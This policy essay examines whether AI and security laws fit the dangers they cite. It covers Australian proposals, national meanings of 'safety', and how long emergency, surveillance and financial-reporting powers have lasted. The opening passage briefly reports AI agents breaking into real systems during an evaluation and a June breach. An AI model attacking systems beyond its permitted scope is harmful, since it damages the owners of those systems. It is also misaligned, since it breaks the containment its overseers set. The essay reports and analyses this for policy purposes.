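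Independent evaluation is harder to judge. It might have revealed that the model would break into systems, but the UK institute's agents attacked real targets during an evaluation. A law that requires more testing should therefore apply the same containment rules to the testers, including government ones. The chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, also questioned whether the plan has enough qualified people.

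The proposed criminal offence fits its stated danger least well so far. According to Information Age, a developer would be guilty if its model "engages in harmful conduct" and it had not done what it reasonably could to stop this. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* calls this a world first, though the form is familiar. Since 2024 an Australian company has committed a crime if somebody acting for it bribes a foreign official, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Bribery is legally defined, but "harmful conduct" by a model could mean hacking a hospital, defaming a minister or giving bad medical advice. A developer could also be liable for something a stranger did with a model it had released for download.

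The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, defended the idea by saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". That is a good reason for some kind of liability. In June OpenAI could have argued that it had no warning of this behaviour, but after Hugging Face a developer would find that argument much harder to make. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, wants criminal liability for the people in charge because, he says, it is "almost impossible" to fine such rich companies enough. But a narrower offence, limited to acts that would be crimes if a person did them deliberately, would cover the June breach and meet most of his concern without extending to what a chatbot says. The government has not explained why it might need a broader one. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws.

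Securing vulnerable systems is the least restrictive measure because it limits nobody's rights. A server that obeys instructions from strangers is a hazard whether the stranger is a person or an AI, and the review recommends replacing old technology and putting fewer systems on the internet. Rules for developers are still needed, because agents can attack many systems and the owners of those systems cannot fix every flaw first. But a minister who talks only about OpenAI's failures has left part of the third question unanswered.

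The government announced an Office of AI and Australian Standards for AI in July, two months before it knew about the breach. Its headline promises then concerned creative workers and data centres, as Gupta (2026) reported in *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules*. The breach gave ministers a stronger argument for a law they already wanted, which is a reason to check each clause but poor evidence that they are using the danger as a pretext. Ministers who needed a pretext would have had little reason to call the privacy harm minor, and two of the proposed duties directly address the June failures. On the present evidence, the danger is real, the duties to contain agents and report incidents fit it, and the criminal offence is too wide as worded. Ministers could still fix the wording, since the review only asked departments to consider options.

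### What "safety" protects in different countries

The first question assumes that everyone knows what safety means. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official AI texts from the EU, the United States and China, published between 2023 and 2025. They moved a window of 15 words through the texts and recorded which terms appeared together. For each pair of terms *x* and *y* they calculated:

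NPMI = ln[*p*(*x*,*y*) ÷ (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*))] ÷ −ln *p*(*x*,*y*)

Here *p* is the share of windows that contain a term, or both terms. A score of 0 means that two terms meet as often as chance would predict, and 1 means that they always appear together. The terms closest to "safety" were:

| | Closest term | Next closest |
|---|---|---|
| EU | health (0.517) | security (0.319) |
| United States | robustness (0.383) | reliability (0.342) |
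| China | stability (0.242) | evaluation or testing (0.226) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same terms to mean different things: a product that must not injure people or violate their rights, a system that must work reliably, and a service that must not disturb social order. They argue that talks on shared safety rules can therefore produce agreement only on wording.

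The evidence for this is uneven. In the American sample, "robustness" appears in only 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety". If the window moves one word at a time, a single mention would appear in exactly 15 windows, so the main American finding may rest on one sentence. The sample also includes President Biden's order on AI, which is no longer in force. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so some of the blending that Guo and Zhang attribute to the state may come from the language. They also warn that policy texts show how governments describe their rules, which may differ from how officials enforce them.

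The Chinese finding has better support outside the study. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. To check this, a 2024 technical standard requires developers to keep a bank of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The same rules and standard also cover discrimination, fraud and violence, so a developer that wants to protect its users has to build political censorship as well. The government states the political aim openly, so this is not a pretext. The rules fail the test because protecting a ruling party from criticism does not justify limiting speech.

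The critic Gregory argues that governments in general are turning safety into obedience. China's rules fit that description well. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic fits in part, because officials punished a company for keeping limits on what its models would do for them. Australia's proposals so far do not fit, because their purpose is to stop agents from breaking into other people's computers, and a developer could comply even if its chatbot criticised the government. A useful check is to ask who would be hurt if a model disobeyed the rule. The rule protects safety in the ordinary sense if disobedience would harm a patient or a company whose server is hacked, but not if it would harm only an official's reputation.

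### Warning signs in a bill

A reader can look for most of these problems in the text of a bill and the papers that ministers publish with it. None of them proves bad faith, but each one gives the bill's sponsors something to explain:

- The bill forbids "harmful" or "unsafe" conduct without naming an injury, a loss or an existing crime.
- Ministers cite an incident that the bill's strongest power would not have prevented.
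- The duties begin when a company releases a model, although the incident happened during testing, or the other way round.
- The same penalty applies to breaking into a computer and to giving an offensive answer.
- The supporting papers compare the bill with doing nothing and do not mention cheaper fixes, especially ones the government would have to carry out itself.
- Government laboratories and agencies are exempt, although their agents could do the same damage.
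- The government asks legislators to vote before it has published the evidence, or at least shown it to a committee that can report on it.
- A clause appeared in an earlier proposal with a different justification.
- The sponsors reject a narrower amendment and cannot name a case that it would miss.

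## Judging how long a power will last from emergency and surveillance laws

A bill can pass all these checks and still create a power that outlasts the danger it was meant to address. Those who call a power temporary are usually the ones asking for it, and they cannot bind their successors. The base rate, meaning how often powers of the same kind have ended in the past, is a better guide to how long a power will last than their assurances.

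Famous cases make powers seem to last more often than they do, because historians write more about the ones that survived. Suppose that 30 out of 100 emergency laws last and 70 lapse. If historians write about 90% of the laws that last and 10% of those that lapse, a reader will see 27 lasting laws and 7 lapsed ones, and conclude that 79% of emergency laws last. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing a group of powers before finding out what happened to them, then counting them all.

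### The sixteen sections due to expire in 2005

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September, by 357 votes to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. Sixteen of its sections on surveillance and information sharing were due to expire on 31 December 2005 under a sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Some of the sixteen were already notorious, and others were obscure, such as one that let investigators seize voicemail with a warrant.

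In December 2005 the House voted 251 to 174 to renew the Patriot Act's expiring sections, but the Senate blocked the bill in a 52–47 vote, according to The Brewton Standard's *Patriot Act set to expire at end of 2005* (2005). Congress postponed the deadline twice, by about five weeks each time, and reached a deal in March 2006. The deal made 14 of the 16 sections (88%) permanent and extended the other two until the end of 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005*. Those two lapsed in 2020.

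That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The Congressional Research Service's *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* points out that some of the sections limited the government. Section 223, for example, dealt with officials' liability for privacy violations. A count of powers should not include safeguards, though leaving out section 223 barely changes the result (13 of 15). A bigger problem is that Congress decided all sixteen sections in one package. Sixteen separate votes would be decent evidence of how legislators treat expiring powers, but this was closer to a single decision.

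The fact that a power became permanent also doesn't show whether it was useful. An official testified that investigators had used section 201, which allowed wiretaps for more terrorism offences, four times in two cases. One case concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader who tried to buy hand grenades to bomb abortion clinics. Few people would object to that wiretap, but critics could argue that existing explosives laws already allowed it. Congress still made the section permanent.

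### How "relevant" came to mean nearly every phone call

Section 215 was one of the two that stayed temporary. It amended the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), under which a special court approves intelligence surveillance in secret. Before 2001, the FBI could ask that court for records from only four kinds of business: transport carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. The FBI also needed specific facts suggesting that the person the records were about was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 let the FBI ask for "any tangible things" if it wanted them for an authorised investigation.

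Congress tried to tighten this in 2006 by requiring reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant" to an investigation. Government lawyers then used the new word to justify a much larger programme. The National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting phone records in bulk since late 2001 on the president's authority alone, and the phone companies had become nervous because reporters were investigating. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), the work of an independent federal agency, sets out the argument that the lawyers made to the court:

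1. Terrorists' calls are hidden among billions of other calls.
2. Analysts can find them by tracing chains of contacts, but only if they have the records in bulk.
3. All the records are therefore relevant, even though most have nothing to do with terrorism.

The lawyers' memorandum is dated 23 May 2006. Judge Malcolm Howard approved the programme the next day without an opinion explaining why, and the court renewed it about every ninety days. The court first published its reasoning in August 2013, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme to the press.

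The court did limit analysts to searching from phone numbers that they had reason to link to terrorism, but they could follow each number's contacts for three steps. If every phone had contact with 100 others, three steps could reach a million phones. The NSA also ran an alert list that automatically checked new records against nearly 18,000 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had met the court's standard. The board found no bad faith in this and blamed the programme's size and complexity.

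Section 215 always had an expiry date, but the date did little to expose the section's use for the phone programme. In 2005 and 2006, Congress publicly debated how to renew the section while government lawyers secretly planned to base the programme on it. Librarians campaigned so hard against the section that people called it the "library provision", but most of the public could not object to the phone programme because they had never heard of it.

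### What the phone records were worth

According to the *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board report*, the board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found without it. Three of the board's five members also thought the programme was illegal, and the other two dissented on that point.

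In 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, by 338 votes to 88 in the House and 67 to 32 in the Senate, a day after section 215 had briefly expired. The act required the government to request records using a "specific selection term", such as a person, account or address, and barred it from requesting the records of a whole state or phone company. The government could still obtain the records of a suspect's contacts. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that the NSA still received 151 million call records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, including duplicates.

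The narrower programme was not much more useful. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020) summarises the board's second review, which found that 15 intelligence reports had drawn on the call records since 2015. Two of them gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one of those led to an investigation. In 2018 the NSA announced that it was deleting three years of records because phone companies had sent it data it had no authority to receive. The agency suspended the programme in 2019.

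Official reviews had helped to narrow section 215, but even then Congress did not vote to end it. Congress had already extended the expiry date nine times, by between five weeks and four and a half years, counting the extensions listed in Liu's *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (2021) and by the Congressional Research Service. In March 2020 the House passed a tenth extension, which would have ended the call-records programme and kept the rest. Two senators, Rand Paul and Mike Lee, threatened to delay it with long speeches, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. Congress was busy with coronavirus relief, as GBH's *With Old GOP Consensus Changed, Senate Set To Resume Debate On FISA* (2020) reported, and so section 215 expired on 15 March. The Senate passed an amended version of the House bill in May, but the two chambers never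 agreed on a final text.

It has not ended completely, because the old version still applies to investigations and offences that began before the expiry date. The US intelligence director's office (ODNI) counted six orders in 2023, eight in 2024 and three in 2025, and had identified none under the narrower pre-2001 rules that apply to new cases (*Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities*, 2026).

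The small number of orders is also slightly misleading because the FBI can get records under other powers. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told Congress that the FBI had made about 29,000 requests in 2025 through national security letters, which let it demand phone, credit and bank records without a court order. Those letters are an older power, and the figures don't show that the FBI uses them to replace section 215. But anyone checking whether a kind of surveillance has ended should count every power that allows it. The lapse also weakened privacy protections, because the explicit ban on collecting business records without a specific search term expired along with the power, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had warned.

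### Britain's temporary terrorism laws

In November 1974, bombs killed 21 people in two Birmingham pubs. Eight days later, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act almost without dissent. The Act let ministers ban organisations and exclude people from Great Britain, and it let the police hold terrorism suspects for up to seven days without charge. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, called these powers "draconian", and they were due to expire after six months.

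Parliament renewed the Act, replaced it in 1976, 1984 and 1989, and regularly voted to renew the later versions. The Labour Party opposed renewal for much of the 1980s and early 1990s, but the government had enough votes to pass it. The sociologist Paddy Hillyard found that the police had detained about 7,000 people in Great Britain under these laws by 1991 and had released 86% of them without charge. The Terrorism Act 2000 made most of the powers permanent, though not the power to exclude people, and extended them to terrorism of every kind.

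Much of this history is weak evidence of a ratchet effect, because the IRA went on bombing British cities into the 1990s and Parliament might reasonably have kept the powers for that long. Parliament's decision to make them permanent in 2000 is stronger evidence, because the Good Friday Agreement had largely ended the conflict two years earlier. A year later, though, supporters of the Act could say that the attacks of 11 September had proved them right.

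One of the powers, detention without charge, later grew and then shrank. After suicide bombers attacked London in July 2005, Tony Blair's government asked for a limit of 90 days. MPs rejected this by 322 votes to 291 but accepted 28 days, subject to yearly renewal. In January 2011 a new government let the limit fall back to 14 days, still twice the original seven. The police had not held anybody for more than 14 days since 2007.

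### France's state of emergency and its cameras

France declared a state of emergency in November 2015, on the night that gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. The emergency let officials search homes and put people under house arrest without asking a judge first. The National Assembly, the lower house of parliament, voted 551 to 6 to extend it for three months. Parliament then extended it five more times, and it lasted almost two years.

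President Emmanuel Macron let the state of emergency end on 1 November 2017, just after signing a law that put weaker versions of its main powers into ordinary law. The Assembly had backed the law by 415 votes to 127 at its first reading. A judge must now approve a search in advance, and officials can confine a suspect to a town but not to a house. Four of the most contested measures were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent. Someone counting states of emergency would record this one as over, even though most of its powers survived in a weaker form.

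France's algorithmic cameras started as an experiment. A 2023 law for the Paris Olympics let the police and transport operators use software that scans video for things like crowd surges or abandoned bags. The trial was limited to sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm, and was due to end on 31 March 2025. The National Assembly passed the law at first reading by 400 votes to 73. *Loi JO2024 passage de flambeau au Conseil constitutionnel* (2023), a statement by the Observatoire des libertés et du numérique, a coalition of civil-liberties groups, called the software mass surveillance and asked the Constitutional Council to strike down the measure. The Council let the trial go ahead.

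An official evaluation found that the software was fairly good at detecting people in forbidden areas but poor at detecting fires, falls and abandoned objects. The upper house nevertheless wanted more time after the Games (Sénat, *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée*). Parliament then added an extension to a bill on transport security. The Council struck down the extension in April 2025 because it had not even an indirect link to the original bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) noted in a later submission to the Council.

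The trial had therefore lapsed, but supporters put it into a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, with a new end date of 31 December 2027. A committee of deputies rejected two amendments to the bill. *Amendement N° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025) would have deleted the extension, and *Amendement N° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) would have ended it a year earlier. During the main debate that December, one deputy complained that some cities already had such cameras, although the law allowed them only for events like the Olympics (Assemblée nationale, *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025*, 2025).

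Parliament agreed to the 2027 date, and the Senate has since voted for a wider trial that would last until the end of 2030. When the National Assembly's version of that bill left the extension out, some deputies tabled an amendment to restore it. If the extension becomes law, a trial for a six-week event in 2024 could run for more than seven years. That would be longer than anyone needs to find out whether the software works, especially since the first evaluation has already produced mixed results.

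### Powers that governments gave up

Britain's Coronavirus Act went through Parliament in less than a week in March 2020, without a formal vote in the Commons. It gave ministers and officials temporary powers to detain people who might be infectious, close premises, postpone elections and relax the duties of care services. Most of these powers had a two-year limit, and MPs had to vote every six months on whether to keep them. MPs voted to keep them by 330 to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 the following March. Those margins were as lopsided as those for counterterrorism laws, but ministers dropped several powers early, and most of the others expired in March 2022.

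The lockdowns differed from the terrorism laws in fairly clear ways. Anyone could follow the number of infections and deaths, and vaccines gave ministers a good moment to declare success. The lockdowns also affected nearly every voter, including supporters of the governing party, and that party's MPs led the rebellion against the restrictions. Terrorism suspects have far less support in Parliament. Britain's identity cards, like the lockdowns, had burdened nearly everybody.

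Ministers may also have given up the Coronavirus Act because they had little need for it. They had imposed most of the lockdown rules in England under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which is permanent, so they could still order another lockdown. The police hardly needed the Coronavirus Act's detention power either. Prosecutors reviewed the charges that police had brought under it in the first year and found that every one was wrong. Governments may find it easy to surrender a power that duplicates another.

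A power can last for decades when the person who holds it also decides whether to renew it, as American national emergencies show. Under a 1976 law, an emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. President Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents of both parties have renewed it ever since. A yearly deadline accomplishes little if the president can extend the emergency just by issuing a short notice. Most of the long-running emergencies support sanctions against foreign governments and individuals, though, so their age doesn't show that presidents have kept control over ordinary Americans.

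Congress can end an emergency only with the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In 2019 it voted to end Donald Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, by 245 to 182 in the House and 59 to 41 in the Senate. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override him. In 2023 Congress voted to end the Covid emergency. President Joe Biden had opposed the resolution but signed it because he was already planning to end the emergency a month later.

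### Evidence from many countries

The best-known statistical work on whether states of emergency go with democratic decline is by the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney. Their paper *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A revised paper, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), also covers 60 democracies, and the version published in *Comparative Politics* in 2021 puts the figure at 75%.

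Both percentages are relative increases. If 5% of democracies would otherwise begin to decline in a given year, a 59% increase would raise that to about 8%, and a 75% increase to about 9%. Most democracies would still not begin to decline that year. The difference between the two estimates suggests that the result depends somewhat on how the researchers set up the analysis.

The evidence that emergencies cause democratic decline is weaker than the evidence that the two are correlated. A war or an economic collapse can lead a government to declare an emergency and also damage democracy by itself. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as a first step. Lührmann and Rooney compare emergencies to a fever, which can be both a symptom of an illness and a danger to the patient. In *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency that can erode democracy*, they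 applied their findings to Trump's border emergency and warned of real risks, but added that American democracy was much more robust than Turkey's, which had collapsed.

The data also miss governments that never declare an emergency. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how a long series of presidential orders by India's government in 2018 and 2019 amounted to undeclared rule by decree. The study also measures the health of a whole democracy, but a drafter usually needs to know whether one power will end. Britain kept its terrorism powers for decades and remained a democracy, so it could count as a success in the data even though anybody who wanted those powers to be temporary would consider it a failure.

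*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, found no robust evidence for the common claim that terrorism leads to democratic decline. It tentatively concludes that populist politics and the growth of a repressive state apparatus matter more than emergency powers as ways terrorism might cause such decline. If so, a new agency with staff, computers and a budget may be a more important warning sign than a declared emergency.

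### The features that went with persistence

| Power | Clear end to the danger? | Who felt the burden | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 PATRIOT Act sections | No | People under investigation, often without knowing it | Permanent after four years |
| Section 215 | No | Nearly every phone user, in secret until 2013 | Lapsed after 18 years, except for older cases |
| Britain's 1974 terrorism powers | Only from 1998 | Mostly Irish people in Britain | Mostly permanent after 26 years |
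| 28-day detention in Britain | No | A handful of suspects | Cut to 14 days after about four years |
| France's state of emergency | No | People searched or confined to their homes | Weaker versions became permanent |
| France's algorithmic cameras | Yes, the Games ended | Crowds who rarely noticed | Lapsed in 2025, then revived until at least 2027 |
| Britain's Coronavirus Act | Yes | Almost everybody | Mostly ended after two years |

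The clearest difference between the powers that lasted and those that ended is who felt the burden. Governments gave up powers that millions of voters found a nuisance, and tended to keep the ones that affected a minority or that people could not see. The French cameras suggest that this can matter more than a clear end to the danger, since the Games ended on schedule but the software stayed. Neither the size of the original majority nor an expiry date separated the two groups, and every power in the table had an expiry date, at least at first.

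Whether a power was being used also affected how long it lasted. British ministers let the 28-day limit lapse after police had stopped using it, and Congress was ready to end the call-records programme once the NSA had switched it off. But sections 201 and 202 of the PATRIOT Act survived even though investigators had rarely used them. A rarely used power seems to end more easily when legislators have to vote on it separately than when it is packaged with popular ones.

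These seven cases come from only three countries, and most are well known, so the pattern is a hypothesis to check against a larger group. Still, nearly all of these security powers survived their first deadline, so a cautious forecaster might learn little from whether another power does. It would be more useful to ask whether the power will exist in some form after ten years, and to count a weaker replacement as partial survival.

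### How far the comparison applies to AI

In several ways, powers over AI look like the emergency and surveillance powers that lasted. Nobody can say when AI will stop being dangerous. The immediate burden falls on a few developers, and most voters will never notice a delayed model. The threshold in Executive Order 14409 is classified and the White House has not published its testing framework, so officials could interpret a phrase like "national security risks" broadly, much as government lawyers did with "relevant". The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended after 18 days, but the export law behind them remains in force, as does the public health law behind Britain's lockdowns.

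Monitoring chatbot users is even closer to the phone programme, because companies scan the conversations of a huge number of people to find a few dangerous ones. Section 215 came up for renewal repeatedly, which gave two senators the chance to stop it, but a company can continue monitoring without anyone's vote.

However, the targets of government powers over AI are much better able to resist them. Phone users could not challenge a programme they did not know about, and terrorism suspects had little influence, whereas Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won a preliminary injunction within weeks. Powers that hurt large AI companies may therefore not last as long as the terrorism cases suggest, but powers whose burdens those companies can tolerate or pass on to their users will meet less resistance.

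The reach of AI rules can also change without a vote. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. If computing becomes cheaper, more developers will exceed that threshold, and if training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below it. The law could then be too broad for some developers and ineffective against others. The old terrorism laws did not have this problem, since a seven-day limit on detention meant the same thing in 1974 and 1994.

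The danger from AI may also grow. Critics of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 complained that it made powers permanent just as the original threat was receding. AI systems, by contrast, are becoming more capable every few months, so a testing requirement still in force in ten years might be justified. Keeping it would count as safety-washing only if the danger had passed or the test no longer measured it.

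The 88% figure describes what Congress did when a deadline forced it to decide whether to keep a power. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act were permanent from the start, so their legislatures may never have to make that decision.

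## Judging how reporting duties on private firms grow

A reporting duty can grow for decades without an emergency or a vote. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 makes banks and other financial firms report on their customers, to help investigators catch money launderers and tax evaders. The Act required the reports to be highly useful but set no minimum amount, so in 1972 the Treasury required firms to report anyone who paid in or took out more than $10,000 in cash in a day.

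The reporting threshold is still $10,000. It would have had to rise to about $72,880 by 2023 to keep up with inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Today's rule is as strict as a threshold of about $1,370 would have been in 1972.

### How the cash reports multiplied

Besides inflation, rule changes also increased reporting. Congress and the Treasury extended the duty to more kinds of firm, including casinos and money-transfer businesses, and from 1987 firms had to add together a customer's separate transactions in a day. The form now has 57 fields, including the customer's gender. Firms filed about 62% more cash reports in 2023 than in 2002. In 2025 they filed roughly 21.5 million, plus 4.8 million reports of suspicious-looking transactions, according to a letter from two members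 of Congress summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026). If the threshold had risen with prices, firms would have filed at least 90% fewer cash reports in every year from 2014.

GAO's *Money Laundering* (1994) concluded that firms could file far fewer reports without harming law enforcement, and that the volume of reports had made the data slow and expensive to analyse. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008) urged banks to make more use of exemptions for low-risk customers. A law that took effect in 2021 required the Treasury to review the reporting thresholds and report by January 2022. By July 2024 the Treasury had not done so, and missing the deadline had no effect on firms' duty to report.

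### Why banks file reports that nobody needs

Banks may exempt some customers, such as established businesses that handle a lot of cash, but large banks told GAO that they rarely do, because an exemption takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing reports. A bank that considers only its own costs will file reports rather than exempt a customer when *n* × *f* is less than *e* + *p* × *F*, where *n* is the number of reports the customer generates in a year, *f* the cost of each, *e* the cost of reviewing an exemption, *p* the chance that an examiner rejects it and *F* the penalty.

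Suppose a restaurant triggers 40 reports a year, and each costs the bank $10 to file, for a total of $400. Exempting the restaurant would cost $300 for the review, plus an expected $200 from a one in 1,000 chance of a $200,000 penalty. The bank therefore saves $100 by filing the reports, even though nobody suspects the restaurant. If examiners promised not to punish honest mistakes, the exemption would be cheaper than reporting. Better software makes the problem worse because it lowers *f*, the cost of filing each report.

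The agencies that receive the reports have even less reason to want fewer, since they don't pay for them. A report that is worth $1 to an investigator and costs a bank $10 is a waste of money, but the investigator is still better off with it. Compliance staff and software vendors also earn their living from the reporting duty.

The total cost is harder to measure, partly because banks use the same staff and systems for several duties. GAO examined 11 banks' costs for 2018 and found that complying with the whole Act took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. This difference gives large banks a small advantage over smaller competitors, and so less reason to oppose the rules.

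Some people are paid to argue for less reporting. Banking associations have long asked for higher thresholds, and Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute wants every threshold to rise with inflation. But the associations want to save a modest cost that their members have already learned to manage, while police forces warn that criminals will escape if thresholds rise. The customers named in the reports, most of whom have done nothing wrong, have no comparable lobby.

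### What investigators get from the reports

Agencies used the Treasury's main search system to open about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The figure misses some use, because it leaves out searches on some agencies' own systems and because investigators can read some details in a list of results without opening a report. It can also overstate use, because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once without reading them.

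The agencies value the reports much more than that percentage suggests. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% called them important to investigations or prosecutions, and 47% searched them as a standard step in every case. Investigators described reports that had exposed hidden bank accounts and a business owner who was defrauding a benefits programme. Officials also argued that the reports work by changing how criminals behave. People who split a large deposit into small ones to avoid a report often trigger a suspicious activity report instead.

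These are good reasons to keep some cash reports, but weaker reasons to keep 21.5 million a year. About 64% of the agencies said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead with similar efficiency. The tax agency's criminal investigators, who are unusual in keeping count, found that about 35 cases a year began with a cash report. That count leaves out cases that began another way, so the reports probably helped in many more.

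An unopened report might still be useful one day, as government lawyers argued about phone records. Comparing types of report can test that argument. In 2023 agencies opened 9.8% of recent reports from money-transfer firms and similar businesses, but only 2.7% of those from banks. Over a longer period, they opened 1.5% of the reports that involved petrol stations. The Treasury could therefore exempt many petrol stations and lose relatively little. It could also drop the gender field, which about 60% of agencies rarely or never use.

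AI could change this calculation. The two members of Congress who wanted higher thresholds also wanted banks to use AI in their compliance work. If agencies used it too, they could examine every report, and the reports that now go unopened would become more useful but also more intrusive.

### What the government cut in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has removed or abandoned several financial reporting rules, but it has left the $10,000 threshold alone:

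- In August 2026 it permanently ended a duty on American companies to report their true owners, and it promised to delete the data, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for Millions of Small Business*. FinCEN is the Treasury bureau that runs the reporting system.
- In October it dropped two proposed rules on cryptocurrency, as Pape (2026), in *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*, reported.
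- In November it withdrew a plan to lower a record-keeping threshold for some international transfers from $3,000 to $250, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026).
- The same month it proposed a rule confirming that banks need not check a company's owners again each time it opens an account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026).

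Near the Mexican border, the administration instead expanded reporting duties. In March 2025 it required some money-transfer businesses to report cash transactions above $200, then raised the threshold to $1,000 that September, according to Orrick's *FinCEN updates its money reporting requirement min. from $200 to $1K* (2025).

Most of what the administration abandoned had never taken effect. Companies had begun reporting their owners only in 2024, so few investigators can have depended on the data. Banks had hoped to use the database to check their customers (Sanneh 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*), but they had not built their routines around it. This fits the idea that a duty becomes hard to repeal once people rely on it. But the ownership rule also annoyed millions of small business owners, and the powers that governments gave up in the past were often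 ones that many voters found a nuisance.

The threshold may yet rise. In July 2026 lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise it, and she said officials might, although their current proposal did not include an increase (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*). A U.S. House bill would set the threshold at $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. That figure is less than half of what inflation alone would justify, but the automatic adjustment matters more, because it would stop inflation from expanding the duty whenever Congress did nothing.

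### Europe's temporary permission to scan messages

The European Union has a similar problem with a law that permits companies to scan private messages. In December 2020, its rules on confidential communications began to cover webmail and messaging apps, which removed the legal basis some companies had for scanning messages for child sexual abuse material. The EU passed a temporary exemption in 2021 so they could continue until a permanent law was ready.

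| When | What happened | End date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | EU adopted the exemption | 3 August 2024 |
| April 2024 | EU extended it | 3 April 2026 |
| March 2026 | Parliament rejected a second extension | Lapsed after 3 April 2026 |
| July 2026 | EU passed a new, narrower exemption | 3 April 2028 |

Agence Europe (2024) reported that the first extension was meant to compensate for the lack of agreement on the permanent law, which the European Commission had proposed in 2022. In March 2026 Parliament offered a shorter extension that excluded encrypted messages, but could not agree on terms with the member states. It then rejected the Commission's version by 311 votes to 228, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026).

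The measure formally expired on schedule, but Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat had already said they would keep taking "voluntary action" and scanning messages, according to The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026). They had the systems and the staff, and police forces were relying on the results.

When Parliament voted again in July, 314 members voted to reject the exemption and 276 to keep it, but rejection needed 360 votes, so absent members in effect counted in favour of keeping it. *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the scanning, notes that more than 100 members missed the vote. Opponents did win an amendment that excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. They might not have won it if the old exemption had been permanent.

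Member states and the Commission now want the permanent law to keep voluntary scanning, while Parliament would replace it with compulsory orders aimed at suspects. Negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). But according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, the German Bar Association warned that the Irish presidency of the Council wanted to delete the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The Association fears that companies could then scan messages on people's phones before encrypting them. Negotiators still disagreed at the start of December, and the next talks were planned for the 8th.

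### The evidence from the scanning

The scanning finds a lot of real abuse material. Meta identified about 1.5 million items linked to EU users in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). Europol, the EU's police agency, handled 1.1 million tips from an American child-protection centre in 2025, as reported in Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. Some tips lead police to children who are still being abused and whom they might not have found otherwise.

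The Commission could not establish how much harm the scanning prevents or how many innocent people it affects. Only five companies filed the reports that the exemption requires, and none used the standard form, which they said had arrived too late. Several governments sent partial figures or none. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, quotes the Commission's admission that the "available data are insufficient" to judge proportionality (Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*).

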